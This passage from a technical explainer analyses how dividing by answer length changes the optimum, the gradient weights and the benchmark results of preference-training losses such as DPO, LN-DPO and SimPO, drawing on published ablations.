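This leaves a factor Z₁(x)^|y|, which grows with length. In the small example, the factors are 1.25 and 1.25² = 1.5625, and they restore 0.75 and 0.25. The correction is large for longer answers. In the example with four answers, applying the stated inverse with a single constant would give 0.545 to the short good answer, 0.455 to the short bad one, and less than 10⁻⁵⁰ to each of the long ones.

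The error does not affect their loss, because they never use the formula for the inverse to obtain it. They apply F to both sides of π = F⁻¹TFπref and work with the equation Fπ = TFπref. Each of the three operations on that line contributes a constant that depends only on the prompt. Collecting them into one constant Z(x) and taking logarithms gives

r(x,y) = (β/|y|) · log[π(y|x)/πref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

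The last term cancels between the two answers of a pair, which leaves the loss of LN-DPO. Solving for the policy gives πref(y|x) · exp(|y| · r(x,y)/β) · Z(x)^(−|y|). This is the optimum found above, with c(x) = β · log Z(x). The policy divides by Z(x) once per token, rather than once per answer as in DPO.

The derivation is consistent, then, but it also reveals what the average assumes. The operation T solves a KL-regularized problem for the policies after F has transformed them. Written out, LN-DPO's optimum is the policy π that maximizes

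E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(Fπ ‖ Fπref), with answers drawn from Fπ

The expected reward is taken over answers drawn from the geometric-mean policy Fπ, while users receive answers drawn from π. The two can be very different. In the earlier toy model, the geometric-mean policy was uniform over more than a million answers. Grinsztajn and colleagues want preference training to be insensitive to length, like supervised fine-tuning, which explains why someone might choose F but does not justify maximizing reward over answers that the model rarely writes.

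### Does LN-DPO maximize reward with a penalty per token?

A more intuitive way to justify the average is to divide the KL penalty by length. Instead of charging for an answer's total log-ratio, one charges for its average:

maximize E[ r(x,y) − (β/|y|) · log[π(y|x)/πref(y|x)] ], with answers drawn from π

This objective looks like the natural counterpart of LN-DPO, but its optimum is slightly different. In the Lagrangian calculation for the ordinary objective, differentiating the penalty leaves an extra β, which disappears into the normalizing constant. With the penalty divided by length, setting the derivative to zero gives

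r(x,y) − (β/|y|) · (log[π(y|x)/πref(y|x)] + 1) + λ = 0

The extra term is now β/|y|. It depends on the answer's length, so it cannot join a constant. Writing c′(x) for −λ, the solution satisfies

(β/|y|) · log[π(y|x)/πref(y|x)] = r(x,y) − c′(x) − β/|y|

Compared with LN-DPO's optimum, this one treats each answer as if its reward were lower by β/|y|. With β = 2, the reduction is 0.005 for a 400-token answer and 0.2 for a 10-token answer. This hardly changes the comparison between two long answers, but it puts a very short answer at a disadvantage against a longer one.

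In the four-answer example, β is large relative to the lengths, so the difference is substantial. With β = 55, the per-token penalty gives probabilities of 0.112 for the short good answer, 0.683 for the long good one, 0.094 for the short bad one and 0.111 for the long bad one. The long bad answer is more likely than the short bad one, the reverse of LN-DPO's ranking. A longer answer can have a larger total log-ratio for the same penalty, so the objective penalizes the same amount of drift less on long answers.

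The objection in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, that length normalization trains for average instead of total reward, is based on this kind of objective. The paper's method gives tokens different weights and keeps the total weight equal to the length of the answer. Removing the length factor lowered scores on two of three benchmarks, and the paper tentatively offers this objection as an explanation.

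Whether that describes LN-DPO depends on how a token's reward is defined. If it is β times the token's log-ratio, then at LN-DPO's optimum the average over the answer is r − c and the total is |y| · (r − c). The labels determine the average, but the resulting policy still maximizes the expected total rather than the average, with the ordinary KL penalty. The criticism is better put in terms of the labels. DPO treats the reward behind them as the value of a whole answer, while LN-DPO treats it as a value per token and multiplies it by the length. If annotators judged whole answers, LN-DPO's policy is optimal for a different reward from the one behind their labels.

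The same paper calls its solution only near-optimal, because its weighted log-probabilities may not correspond to a proper probability distribution. The derivation assumes they do, and an appendix bounds the resulting error. Dividing by length has the same problem, since the geometric means of token probabilities do not sum to one across responses.

### SimPO and equal perplexity

SimPO has no reference policy, but without its margin it is the same loss as LN-DPO with a reference πref that chooses every token uniformly from a vocabulary of V tokens, including the end marker. Any answer y has probability V^(−|y|) under this reference, so its average log-probability is −log V, whatever its length. This constant cancels between the two answers, leaving the difference between their average log-probabilities under the policy, as in SimPO.

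The reference that SimPO implies is uniform over next tokens. An answer's probability under it falls exponentially with length, so dividing the log-probability by length gives the same number for every answer. A uniform distribution over whole answers would not have this effect, because it gives every answer the same log-probability, and dividing that by length gives a different number for each length.

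With the constant log V absorbed into c(x), SimPO's optimum without the margin is

(1/|y|) · log π(y|x) = (r(x,y) − c(x)) / β

Answers with equal rewards must therefore have equal average log-probability, and so equal perplexity, regardless of their length. The three losses impose different conditions on equally good answers:

| Loss | What must be equal for equally good answers |
|---|---|
| DPO | Summed log-ratio |
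| LN-DPO | Average log-ratio |
| SimPO without margin | Average log-probability, and therefore perplexity |

Suppose annotators are indifferent between "Canberra" and the full sentence as answers to the earlier question about the capital of Australia. The reference model made the word 1.7 times as likely as the sentence, and DPO's optimum keeps that ratio. LN-DPO's optimum changes the average log-probability per token of both answers by the same amount. If the change is +0.05, the word is 1.3 times as likely as the sentence, and if it is −0.05, the word is 2.4 times as likely. SimPO's optimum makes the two averages equal. If both are −0.4, the word has a probability of 0.449 and the sentence 0.041, so the word is 11 times as likely.

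This follows from the formula for any two equally good answers, because their log-probabilities must be proportional to their lengths. SimPO's optimum need not produce mostly short text, because there are many more possible long answers than short ones, and their combined probability can be large even if each is unlikely.

SimPO depends on the full-coverage assumption much more than LN-DPO does. A fine-tuned reference policy already gives random strings of tokens almost no probability. A uniform reference gives a random string the same probability as a fluent answer of equal length, so only the labels could rule it out, and preference datasets do not contain comparisons with random strings. In practice, SimPO starts from a fine-tuned model, and Meng and colleagues use a small learning rate to stay near it. The starting point therefore strongly influences the trained policy, even though it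 does not appear in the loss or the optimum.

The earlier result holds only without the margin. With a margin γ, the expected loss on a pair is no longer lowest when the difference in implicit reward equals the difference in true reward. For γ = 1, it is lowest at an implicit difference of 1.65 when the true difference is 1, and at 2.88 when the true difference is 2. If three answers have true rewards 0, 1 and 2, the two steps of 1 add up to an implicit difference of 3.30 between the best and worst answers, but the loss on that pair is lowest at 2.88. No policy can minimize the loss on all three pairs, so the optimum is a compromise that depends on how often each pair occurs in the data.

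*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) approaches SimPO from reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus. This objective rewards the policy for keeping its answers varied instead of penalizing it for moving away from a reference policy. The optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r/α), where α is the weight of the bonus. Solving for the reward gives r = α · log π(y|x) + α · log Z(x), and the α · log Z(x) term cancels as in DPO. The resulting loss has no reference policy, but it uses the summed log-probability.

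Çağatan and Akgün state that the division by length does not follow from this derivation. They call both the division and the margin "post-hoc" modifications, and describe the division as scaling the weight α with the length of the answer. Scaling α this way in the objective itself would add the β/|y| term from the per-token calculation, so SimPO is not the exact solution of the modified objective either.

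They also trained models directly on an entropy bonus divided by length, giving each sampled answer the reward r(x,y) − (β/|y|) · log π(y|x). Up to a constant, this is the per-token objective with the uniform next-token reference. They divided by length because a policy could otherwise increase the bonus by writing longer answers. They tested Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit TL;DR.

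At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, all three model sizes soon overoptimized, meaning that the reward model's scores became a poor guide to quality. Training with the usual KL penalty remained stable at that rate for the two larger models. At 10⁻⁷, the smallest model improved on its starting point, but it did about as well without an entropy bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did not beat its starting point at either of the lower rates tested. It also behaved worse than both the smaller and the larger model, which may be chance because each configuration had only one run.

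These results are evidence about the per-token objective without a learned reference, not about SimPO as people use it. SimPO trains on a fixed set of answers, and Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the fixed data and the margin provide some of the stability that a reference policy would. The experiments still make it harder to attribute SimPO's success to the objective that Çağatan and Akgün derive it from.

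### Why β changes scale

The earlier conversion for pairs of equal length, from β in LN-DPO to β/n in DPO, also holds for the optimum. If every answer has n tokens, the factor |y| in LN-DPO's optimum is the constant n, so LN-DPO with β has the same optimal policy as DPO with β/n.

Published settings roughly follow this rule. When Grinsztajn and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities, the best β rose from 0.1 to 3 in DPO and from 0.01 to 0.3 in IPO. They describe the increase as tenfold in their main text, but the values in their appendix differ by a factor of 30 in both cases, which would correspond to answers of about 30 tokens. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* raised β from 0.005 to 2.0, a factor of 400, for the version with length normalization. The preferred and rejected answers in its training data averaged 357 and 366 tokens, so the rule would have suggested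 a β of about 1.8.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* uses the same conversion in a proof, setting the length-normalized β to n₀ times the ordinary β, where n₀ is the mean length. The paper's method learns a scale for each prompt, meant to reflect how noisy that prompt's preferences are. Proposition 4.3 considers two prompts whose answers have the same mean length but vary in length by different amounts. It assumes that the two answers in each comparison are equally long and that the difference in average log-ratio is the same in every comparison.

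Under these conditions the summed difference is proportional to length, so it varies more for the prompt with more variable lengths. The fitting procedure then assigns that prompt a larger scale, even though its preferences are no noisier. With averages, both prompts get the same scale. The proposition assumes that the per-token difference stays constant as length changes, as it does at LN-DPO's optimum. At DPO's optimum the summed difference would be constant instead, and averaging would make the difference vary with length. The paper also warns that matching the two coefficients at the mean length does not make the KL regularization equal.

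The best β in an experiment depends on more than how strong the KL penalty should be. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that β also multiplies the gradient and so affects the size of each training step. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with ordinary DPO, plain gradient descent and a fixed learning rate. At very small β the model hardly moved, although it should have drifted the most if β only controlled the penalty. The KL divergence on held-out data peaked at 0.83 per token for β = 0.002 and fell to 0.54 for β = 0.01. Adaptive optimizers partly hide this effect because they rescale the steps.

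The change of units therefore predicts a thirtyfold or 400-fold shift in the best β, but such a shift does not confirm that the two methods have the same target.

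## How does dividing by length change each training update?

Preference training usually stops long before the loss reaches its minimum. Meng and colleagues trained on their preference data once, with learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. After such a short run, a model's behaviour depends more on the direction of its updates than on the policy that unlimited training would produce. Each update follows the gradient of the loss, the vector of its derivatives with respect to the model's parameters.

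### The weight on each token

The derivative of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z). The reference policy is frozen, so its log-probabilities have no gradient of their own. For a single pair, this gives

DPO: ∇L = −β · w · [ Σₜ ∇log π(y⁺ₜ) − Σₜ ∇log π(y⁻ₜ) ]

LN-DPO: ∇L = −β · w · [ (1/|y⁺|) · Σₜ ∇log π(y⁺ₜ) − (1/|y⁻|) · Σₜ ∇log π(y⁻ₜ) ]

Here π(yₜ) is short for the probability of a token given the prompt and the earlier tokens. SimPO's gradient has the same form as LN-DPO's. The factor w is σ(s⁻ − s⁺) in LN-DPO and σ(s⁻ − s⁺ + γ) in SimPO, where s⁺ and s⁻ are the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers. In both, w is large when the policy ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks as the policy learns to rank the pair correctly.

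DPO and LN-DPO start with w = 0.5 for every pair because all implicit rewards are zero. SimPO's initial w depends on the two average log-probabilities and the margin γ. With γ = 1.6, which Meng and colleagues used for one Mistral model, a pair whose answers have equal averages starts with w = 0.83.

In DPO, every token in a preference pair has a weight of size β · w, positive in the preferred answer and negative in the rejected one, so a longer answer has more total weight. With length normalization, the size is β · w/|y|, where |y| is the answer's length. The two answers then have equal total weight, and each token in the shorter answer counts for more than each token in the longer one.

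For a pair with answers of 400 and 100 tokens, at w = 0.5, the mean length is 250 tokens, so β = 0.01 for DPO corresponds to β = 2.5 for LN-DPO.

| Weight on | DPO, long answer preferred | LN-DPO, long answer preferred | DPO, short answer preferred | LN-DPO, short answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each preferred token | +0.005 | +0.0031 | +0.005 | +0.0125 |
| Each rejected token | −0.005 | −0.0125 | −0.005 | −0.0031 |
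| Whole preferred answer | +2 | +1.25 | +0.5 | +1.25 |
| Whole rejected answer | −0.5 | −1.25 | −2 | −1.25 |

LN-DPO pushes each token of the short answer four times as hard as each token of the long one. It pushes tokens up in the preferred answer and down in the rejected one. If all tokens responded equally, and only to their own push, LN-DPO would change the summed log-probabilities of both answers by the same amount, while DPO would change the long answer's sum four times as much as the short one's.

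The same weights determine how much each pair contributes to a batch. LN-DPO gives a token in a pair of 20-token answers 20 times the weight of a token in a pair of 400-token answers. DPO gives both tokens equal weight, so the long pair's total weight is 20 times the short pair's. Meng and colleagues conclude that long sequences dominate DPO training.

As training proceeds, w limits this dominance because DPO's implicit rewards grow faster for long answers. Suppose the policy has raised every preferred token's log-probability by 0.1 and lowered every rejected token's by 0.1. Under DPO with β = 0.01, w falls to 0.31 for the 400-token pair but only to 0.49 for the 20-token pair. The long pair then has 13 times the total weight of the short one, down from 20. Under LN-DPO with β = 2.5, w is 0.38 for both pairs.

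Meng and colleagues used Adam, an adaptive optimizer, with batches of 128 pairs. Adam rescales the combined gradient of the batch, so the relative weights of tokens, answers and pairs within a batch still affect the update.

### Tokens that both answers share

In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) study models that extract structured records from text, where the preferred and rejected outputs often differ only in a few labels. They point out that if two answers begin with the same tokens, DPO's gradient for that opening is exactly zero, because the contexts also match and the positive and negative weights cancel. After the first difference the contexts differ, so the gradients for identical tokens need not cancel.

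With length normalization, the shared opening cancels only if the two answers are equally long. Otherwise, each shared token keeps a weight of β · w · (1/|y⁺| − 1/|y⁻|). In the example, this weight is −0.0094 when the long answer is preferred and +0.0094 when the short one is. Lowering a shared token's log-probability by 1 reduces the long answer's average by 0.0025 and the short answer's by 0.01. When the long answer is preferred, this improves its ranking but makes both answers less likely and teaches the model nothing about how they differ.

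Fodeh and colleagues include length normalization as an option in their method. The outputs in one of their datasets range from 35 to 1,140 tokens, and they did not want long outputs to dominate training merely because they contain more records. Adding normalization raised six of seven extraction scores by 0.2 to 1.3 points and lowered the other by 0.3. These small differences can't be attributed to normalizing the preference loss alone, because the method also normalized an extra term that protects the likelihood of preferred tokens.

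### Learning when to stop

The marker that ends an answer is also a token, so its weight comes from the same table. When the long answer is preferred, both losses make stopping more likely after the 400-token text and less likely after the 100-token text. DPO weights these two changes equally, while LN-DPO gives the change after the 100-token text four times the weight of the other.

With the lengths reversed, LN-DPO puts a weight of +0.0125 on stopping after the short preferred answer and only −0.0031 on stopping after the long rejected one. The negative weight can be counterproductive, because if the rejected answer was too long, making its end marker less likely trains the model to write even more at that point. DPO weights this update as heavily as the useful one on the preferred answer, while LN-DPO weights it a quarter as heavily.

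Training on a preference pair affects when the model stops through ordinary tokens as well as end markers. The next-token probabilities sum to one, so raising the probability of an ordinary token lowers the end marker's probability at that position, and lowering it raises the end marker's. A long preferred answer contains hundreds of ordinary tokens.

A toy model makes it possible to add up these effects. Suppose a single parameter, the end marker's score, controls the chance of stopping, and this chance is h at every step. The derivative of an answer's log-probability with respect to that score is 1 − |y| · h. The 1 comes from the end marker, and each step, including the last, subtracts h. With h = 1/250, the derivative is −0.6 for the 400-token answer and +0.6 for the 100-token answer. When the long answer is preferred, the total push on the end marker's score is

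DPO: 0.005 · (−0.6 − 0.6) = −0.006

LN-DPO: 1.25 · (−0.6/400 − 0.6/100) = −0.0094

Both losses make the toy model less likely to stop, and reversing the labels makes it more likely to stop by the same amounts. In DPO, the contributions of the two end markers cancel, so the effect comes entirely from the long answer's 300 extra steps. In LN-DPO, the steps contribute −h to each average and cancel, so the effect comes entirely from the unequal weights on the end markers. Length normalization changes the source of the effect and, with these settings, makes it about 1.6 times as strong.

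A real model's chance of stopping varies within an answer. It is usually close to zero in the middle of a sentence, where continuing teaches the model little about when to stop, and higher after a complete answer. The comparison of 0.006 with 0.0094 also depends on matching β at the mean length. The direction of the difference is more general, because a length-normalized loss always gives more weight to the end marker of a shorter answer. Preferred short answers can therefore teach a model to stop sooner, and rejected short answers can teach it to stop later.

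The second effect is stronger if preferred answers tend to be longer than rejected ones. The imbalance is small in the Anthropic dialogues, where preferred answers are about 5% longer on average. In a pair with that difference in length, the rejected answer's end marker has about 5% more weight than the preferred answer's.

### Unlikely tokens dominate the gradient

Two tokens with the same weight can have very different effects on an update, because the weight multiplies a gradient whose size depends on the token. *ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) measured the size of ∇log π(yₜ) for individual tokens during SimPO training. Most tokens had small gradients and a few had very large ones. Gradient size had a strong negative correlation with the probability the model gave the token.

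They explain this with the identity ∇log π = ∇π/π, where the denominator is small when the probability is small. Im and colleagues find the same ratio in the gradient of a term they add to the loss, and describe each token's contribution as inversely proportional to its probability.

∇π also shrinks as π does, which makes that description too strong. A language model computes a score for every possible token and turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The derivative of log π(yₜ) with respect to the chosen token's own score is 1 − π(yₜ). This is 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99, 0.5 for a token with probability 0.5, and 0.999 for a token with probability 0.001. Making that last token another thousand times less likely barely changes the derivative, so unlikely tokens dominate mainly because predictable tokens contribute almost nothing.

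As a result, token counts overstate how much more a long answer contributes in DPO. In the earlier example about the capital of Australia, the full sentence has four times as many tokens as "Canberra", but most of them are predictable. The sum of 1 − π(yₜ) is 1.2 for the sentence and 0.8 for the single word, a ratio of only 1.5. Dividing by length gives 0.15 and 0.4, so the word contributes 2.7 times as much as the sentence. Length normalization gives the two answers equal total weight, but when the extra tokens in the long answer are mostly predictable, it overcorrects and the short answer gets the larger update.

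Yoon and colleagues also tested whether training needs the predictable tokens. They compared SimPO on all tokens with two other versions, one using only tokens above the answer's mean token probability and the other using only tokens below it. Each version learned to rank the training pairs using its own set of tokens. On AlpacaEval 2, training on only the predictable tokens brought little or no improvement, while training on only the unlikely ones did better than training on all tokens.

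Their method, ConfPO, keeps only the unlikely tokens, which were about 40% of the total at the start of training, and divides by the number of tokens it keeps, so predictable padding no longer counts toward the length. Across four models, ConfPO raised the length-controlled win rate, which adjusts statistically for differences in answer length, by 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points over SimPO. The smallest gains may be noise, since Meng and colleagues report standard deviations of about one point for raw win rates on this benchmark. Keeping the same number of randomly chosen tokens did worse than ordinary SimPO on both models tested, so using fewer tokens does not explain the gains.

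### The dispute over length in reinforcement learning

Researchers who train reasoning models have a similar argument about Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method. GRPO samples several answers to a question and gives each an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. It then averages the loss over the tokens of each answer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this average penalizes long wrong answers too lightly per token. With an advantage of −1, each token has a weight of −0.01 in a 100-token answer and −0.0025 in a 400-token answer. Dividing by length also favours short answers among the correct ones. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) describes the same bias and reports longer outputs when training included both wrong and correct answers.

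Liu and colleagues removed GRPO's divisions by length and by the standard deviation, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics questions. Its wrong answers on test questions were substantially shorter than after training with GRPO. They removed both divisions at once, so the comparison does not show how much of the effect came from removing the division by length. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the length bias is minor in GRPO, because correct and wrong answers usually contribute about equally to the gradient, but more serious in a later method, Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO).

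GSPO also uses length in its importance ratio. Training reuses answers sampled from a slightly older policy, and an importance ratio corrects for the difference. This ratio is normally the new policy's probability for an answer divided by the old policy's. As *HISPO* (2026) explains, GSPO replaces it with the geometric mean of the token ratios, and its gradient still gives each token a factor of 1/|y|. If every token ratio in a 400-token answer is 1.01, the full ratio is about 54 and the geometric mean is 1.01. The geometric mean varies much less, but *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that it no longer corrects exactly for the change of policy.

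The analogy with preference pairs is limited because GRPO learns from answers that the model samples. For such answers, the gradient of the expected reward is the average of R · ∇log π(y|x), where R is the answer's reward and log π is a sum over tokens. Liu and colleagues show that subtracting a baseline b, such as the group's mean reward, does not change this average, so they conclude that the update should not be divided by length. Dividing by length gives the gradient of a different quantity, the expected value of (R − b)/|y| with b held fixed. The result is therefore a biased estimate of the gradient that GRPO is supposed to follow.

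LN-DPO and SimPO train on a fixed set of pairs, and their gradients are exact for their own losses, so dividing by length is a mistake only if the length-normalized loss has a worse target. Because the pairs are fixed, the rejected answers also stay the same length throughout training, whereas a GRPO model that starts to write longer wrong answers will train on those answers in later steps.

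## What do comparisons with and without length normalization show?

Most of the evidence comes from ablations, in which researchers train the same model with and without the division by length and compare the answers. The usual test is AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares the tested model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Judges tend to favour longer answers, so the benchmark has a length-controlled win rate as well as a raw one. The length-controlled rate comes from a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model being tested, the difference in length between the two answers and the difficulty of the prompt. It is the regression's average prediction over all prompts with the length difference set to zero.

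Two other benchmarks appear in most of these studies, and neither corrects for length. Arena-Hard has 500 mostly technical prompts and measures the win rate against an older version of GPT-4. MT-Bench has 80 prompts, and a judge scores each answer from 1 to 10. Meng and colleagues found that MT-Bench separates training methods poorly, so small differences on it may be due to chance.

### Removing the division from SimPO

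The first prominent ablation is in the 2024 SimPO paper. Meng and colleagues used two versions of Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model. For Mistral-Base, they fine-tuned the pretrained model on example conversations, then trained it on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored answers written by many different models. Mistral-Instruct was already tuned to follow instructions, and they trained it on pairs of its own answers (on-policy data). They then replaced the average log-probability in SimPO with the sum and trained both models again.

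| Measure | Base, average | Base, sum | Instruct, average | Instruct, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate (%) | 21.5 | 11.9 | 32.1 | 19.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate (%) | 20.8 | 13.2 | 34.8 | 19.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2, mean answer length (characters) | 1,868 | 2,345 | 2,193 | 2,067 |
| Arena-Hard, win rate (%) | 16.6 | 9.4 | 21.0 | 16.3 |
| Arena-Hard, mean answer length (tokens) | 699 | 851 | 539 | 679 |

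The summed version did worse on both benchmarks with both models, by far more than the roughly one-point standard deviation of the raw win rates. Meng and colleagues also found long, repetitive text in the answers, although they give no measure of repetition.

In three of the four comparisons, the version without length normalization gave answers that were 22% to 26% longer. In the fourth, Mistral-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2, its answers were 6% shorter, but the length-controlled win rate still fell by 13 points. Longer answers therefore cannot explain all of the loss in quality.

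A poorly chosen β might explain part of it. SimPO worked best with β = 2 for Mistral-Base and β = 2.5 for Mistral-Instruct, but the paper does not give the β used for the summed versions. A sum needs a much smaller β than an average, as in DPO. Suppose one answer has 250 tokens, the other has 200, and both have an average log-probability of −0.5. The sums are −125 and −100, so with β = 2 the implicit rewards differ by 50. Leaving the margin aside, the weight w on the pair is almost exactly 1 if the longer answer is preferred and about 2 × 10⁻²² if the shorter one is. Nearly every pair in which the preferred answer is clearly shorter would then have almost no effect on training. With β = 0.01, the two weights would be 0.56 and 0.44.

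Meng and colleagues knew about this difference in scale. For CPO, which also uses summed log-probabilities without a reference policy, they searched β between 0.01 and 0.1. They may have done the same in the ablation, but a reader cannot tell how much of the 10-to-13-point loss comes from using a sum and how much from its scale.

The SimPO paper explains the result by the reward differences that each model learned on the training pairs. With SimPO, the preferred answer scored higher whatever the difference in length. With the model trained on summed log-probabilities, the preferred answer scored lower when it was the shorter of the two, which the paper takes as a sign that the model had learned little from those pairs. However, both models were scored with SimPO's per-token average, not with the sum that the second model was trained on. Under the sum, a shorter preferred answer usually starts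 with the higher score, so its loss is already low and training on it changes the model little. The finding does show that summed training raises the per-token probabilities of long answers more than those of short ones.

The rank correlation between an answer's average log-probability and its length also supports this. On held-out data, it was 0.82 for the summed version, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. SimPO's correlation was close to that of the model before preference training. But the correlation doesn't reliably predict how long a model's answers are. Although DPO had a higher correlation than SimPO, its answers on AlpacaEval 2 were shorter in three of four settings. For Mistral-Base, SimPO's answers were 26% longer.

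### Adding the division to DPO

Length normalization has less to correct in DPO than in SimPO because DPO's reference policy already cancels the initial effect of length. Meng and colleagues later tested this by adding SimPO's two features to DPO one at a time. Their runs cover most combinations of the three design choices that separate the methods. The last two columns give length-controlled win rates in percent.

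| Loss | Divides by length | Reference policy | Margin | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | no | yes | no | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| LN-DPO | yes | yes | no | 21.0 | 21.7 |
| DPO with margin | no | yes | yes | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| SimPO with sums | no | no | yes | 11.9 | 19.1 |
| SimPO without margin | yes | no | no | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| SimPO | yes | no | yes | 21.5 | 32.1 |

Without a reference policy, dividing by length raised the win rate by 9.6 points for Mistral-Base and 13.0 for Mistral-Instruct. With a reference policy, it raised the win rate by 5.9 points for Mistral-Base but lowered it by 5.1 for Mistral-Instruct. DPO showed a similar pattern on Arena-Hard, where its score rose from 10.4% to 15.2% for Mistral-Base and fell slightly from 16.3% to 15.6% for Mistral-Instruct.

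Meng and colleagues attribute the difference between the two models to the data. They describe a strong length bias in the pairs for Mistral-Base, whereas the preferred and rejected answers for Mistral-Instruct were about equally long. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* reports figures that fit this description. In UltraFeedback, the preferred answers average 269 tokens, 14% more than the rejected ones, which average 235. Meng and colleagues also sampled pairs from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the same method as for Mistral-Instruct, and in those pairs the preferred answers are about 2% shorter than the rejected ones.

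A smaller length gap can explain why dividing by length failed to help Mistral-Instruct, but not why the win rate fell by 5 points. Meng and colleagues add that the reference policy already gives DPO a margin for each pair, but this is equally true of Mistral-Base, where dividing by length did help. They do not report the β for LN-DPO, so a badly matched scale could again be part of the cause.

Ahrabian and colleagues were more positive about LN-DPO. They found that DPO tended to produce long, lower-quality answers, while LN-DPO's answers were more concise and no worse. They did not judge each method by its best run alone, because most developers lack the resources for a full hyperparameter search and need a method that works across many settings. Their comparison therefore depends less on one lucky or unlucky β than the Mistral runs do.

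### Newer results

The 2024 ablation suggests that SimPO depends heavily on length normalization, but Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, report much smaller drops in performance without it. The paper's method, RMiPO, is a version of SimPO that sets the margin separately for each pair. The margin is smaller when the prompt raises the probability of the preferred answer more than that of the rejected one. The paper treats length normalization as an aid to stable training rather than a central part of the method, and reports results without it in an appendix.

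The table below puts these beside the results in their main comparison. It includes α-DPO and SimPER. α-DPO, from *AlphaDPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), also varies SimPO's margin from pair to pair. SimPER trains directly on the difference between the geometric means of the two answers' token probabilities. Each cell gives the AlpacaEval 2 win rate in percent, first with division by length and then without it.

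| Method | Mistral-Instruct, length-controlled | Mistral-Instruct, raw | Llama-3-Instruct, length-controlled | Llama-3-Instruct, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 32.1 / 30.5 | 34.8 / 38.2 | 44.7 / 42.4 | 40.5 / 40.4 |
| α-DPO | 32.3 / 32.0 | 32.6 / 38.4 | 46.6 / 44.4 | 38.1 / 42.6 |
| SimPER | 37.8 / 28.5 | 39.5 / 34.6 | 48.5 / 41.7 | 45.7 / 40.2 |
| RMiPO | 38.1 / 33.7 | 37.0 / 38.8 | 49.1 / 44.4 | 46.3 / 43.1 |
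| DPO (never divides) | 26.8 / 20.3 | 24.9 / 18.0 | 40.3 / 40.2 | 37.9 / 38.1 |

Removing length normalization from SimPO on Mistral-Instruct lowers the score by only 1.6 points, compared with 13.0 in the original ablation. The two papers also differ on whether SimPO with summed log-probabilities beats DPO. Meng and colleagues place it 7.7 points below DPO, and Liao and colleagues place it 10.2 points above.

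The Mistral figures may not be comparable, because the two DPO entries in the last row differ by 6.5 points. DPO has no division to remove, so these entries should agree apart from noise. The main comparison's figures for DPO, SimPO and several other methods match those of Meng and colleagues to the decimal, so the 32.1% is probably their result rather than a new run. The appendix figures seem to come from a different source, since those for α-DPO match the ones that Wu and colleagues had published for their method without length normalization. The 30.5% and 32.1% therefore probably come from models in two different experiments.

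The SimPER figures without the division are also hard to interpret. If the division were simply removed, SimPER's loss would contain the probabilities of whole answers, which are so small that almost all pairs would have a negligible gradient. Yet SimPER without the division reached 28.5% with Mistral-Instruct, up from 17.1% before preference training. Liao and colleagues do not explain what loss they used instead.

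The Llama figures are more credible because the two DPO entries are nearly equal. On Llama, length normalization raises SimPO's length-controlled win rate by 2.3 points and leaves its raw win rate unchanged. All four methods have higher length-controlled win rates with normalization on both models, but the raw results are mixed. On Mistral-Instruct, SimPO's raw win rate exceeds its length-controlled rate by 7.7 points without normalization and by 2.7 points with it. Longer answers would produce such a gap, but Liao and colleagues do not report lengths for these runs.

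*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* tested length normalization in a loss with a reference policy. The method has the starting model judge which of two answers is better and records how much attention it pays to each token when it makes that judgment. Tokens that receive more attention get more weight in a DPO-like loss. An answer's weights add up to its length in the ordinary version and to one in the length-normalized version, so the normalized score is a weighted average. The paper trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the on-policy pairs from Meng and colleagues.

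| Measure | DPO | Token weights, total | Token weights, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled win rate (%) | 49.0 | 60.8 | 62.0 |
| AlpacaEval, raw win rate (%) | 44.7 | 58.3 | 55.7 |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 6.73 | 7.19 | 6.79 |
| Arena-Hard, win rate (%) | 54.0 | 52.1 | 44.6 |

The scale of β is less of a concern in this comparison, because the paper multiplied β by roughly the mean answer length for the averaged version. The best β for each version could still differ.

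Averaging lowered every score that does not correct for length and slightly raised the one that does. Shorter answers could produce this pattern, because a judge biased toward long answers would rate them lower on every measure except the length-controlled rate. But shorter answers cannot fully explain the loss of 7.5 points on Arena-Hard, since SimPO also divides by length and reached 54.9% on that benchmark in the same paper's experiments, slightly more than DPO. Combining averaging with this particular weighting may matter more than averaging alone.

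### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from whether the loss function uses a reference policy. In the original experiments, the largest gain from length normalization comes with a loss function that has no reference policy. With a reference policy, the effect on length-controlled win rate ranges from a gain of nearly 6 points to a drop of 5.

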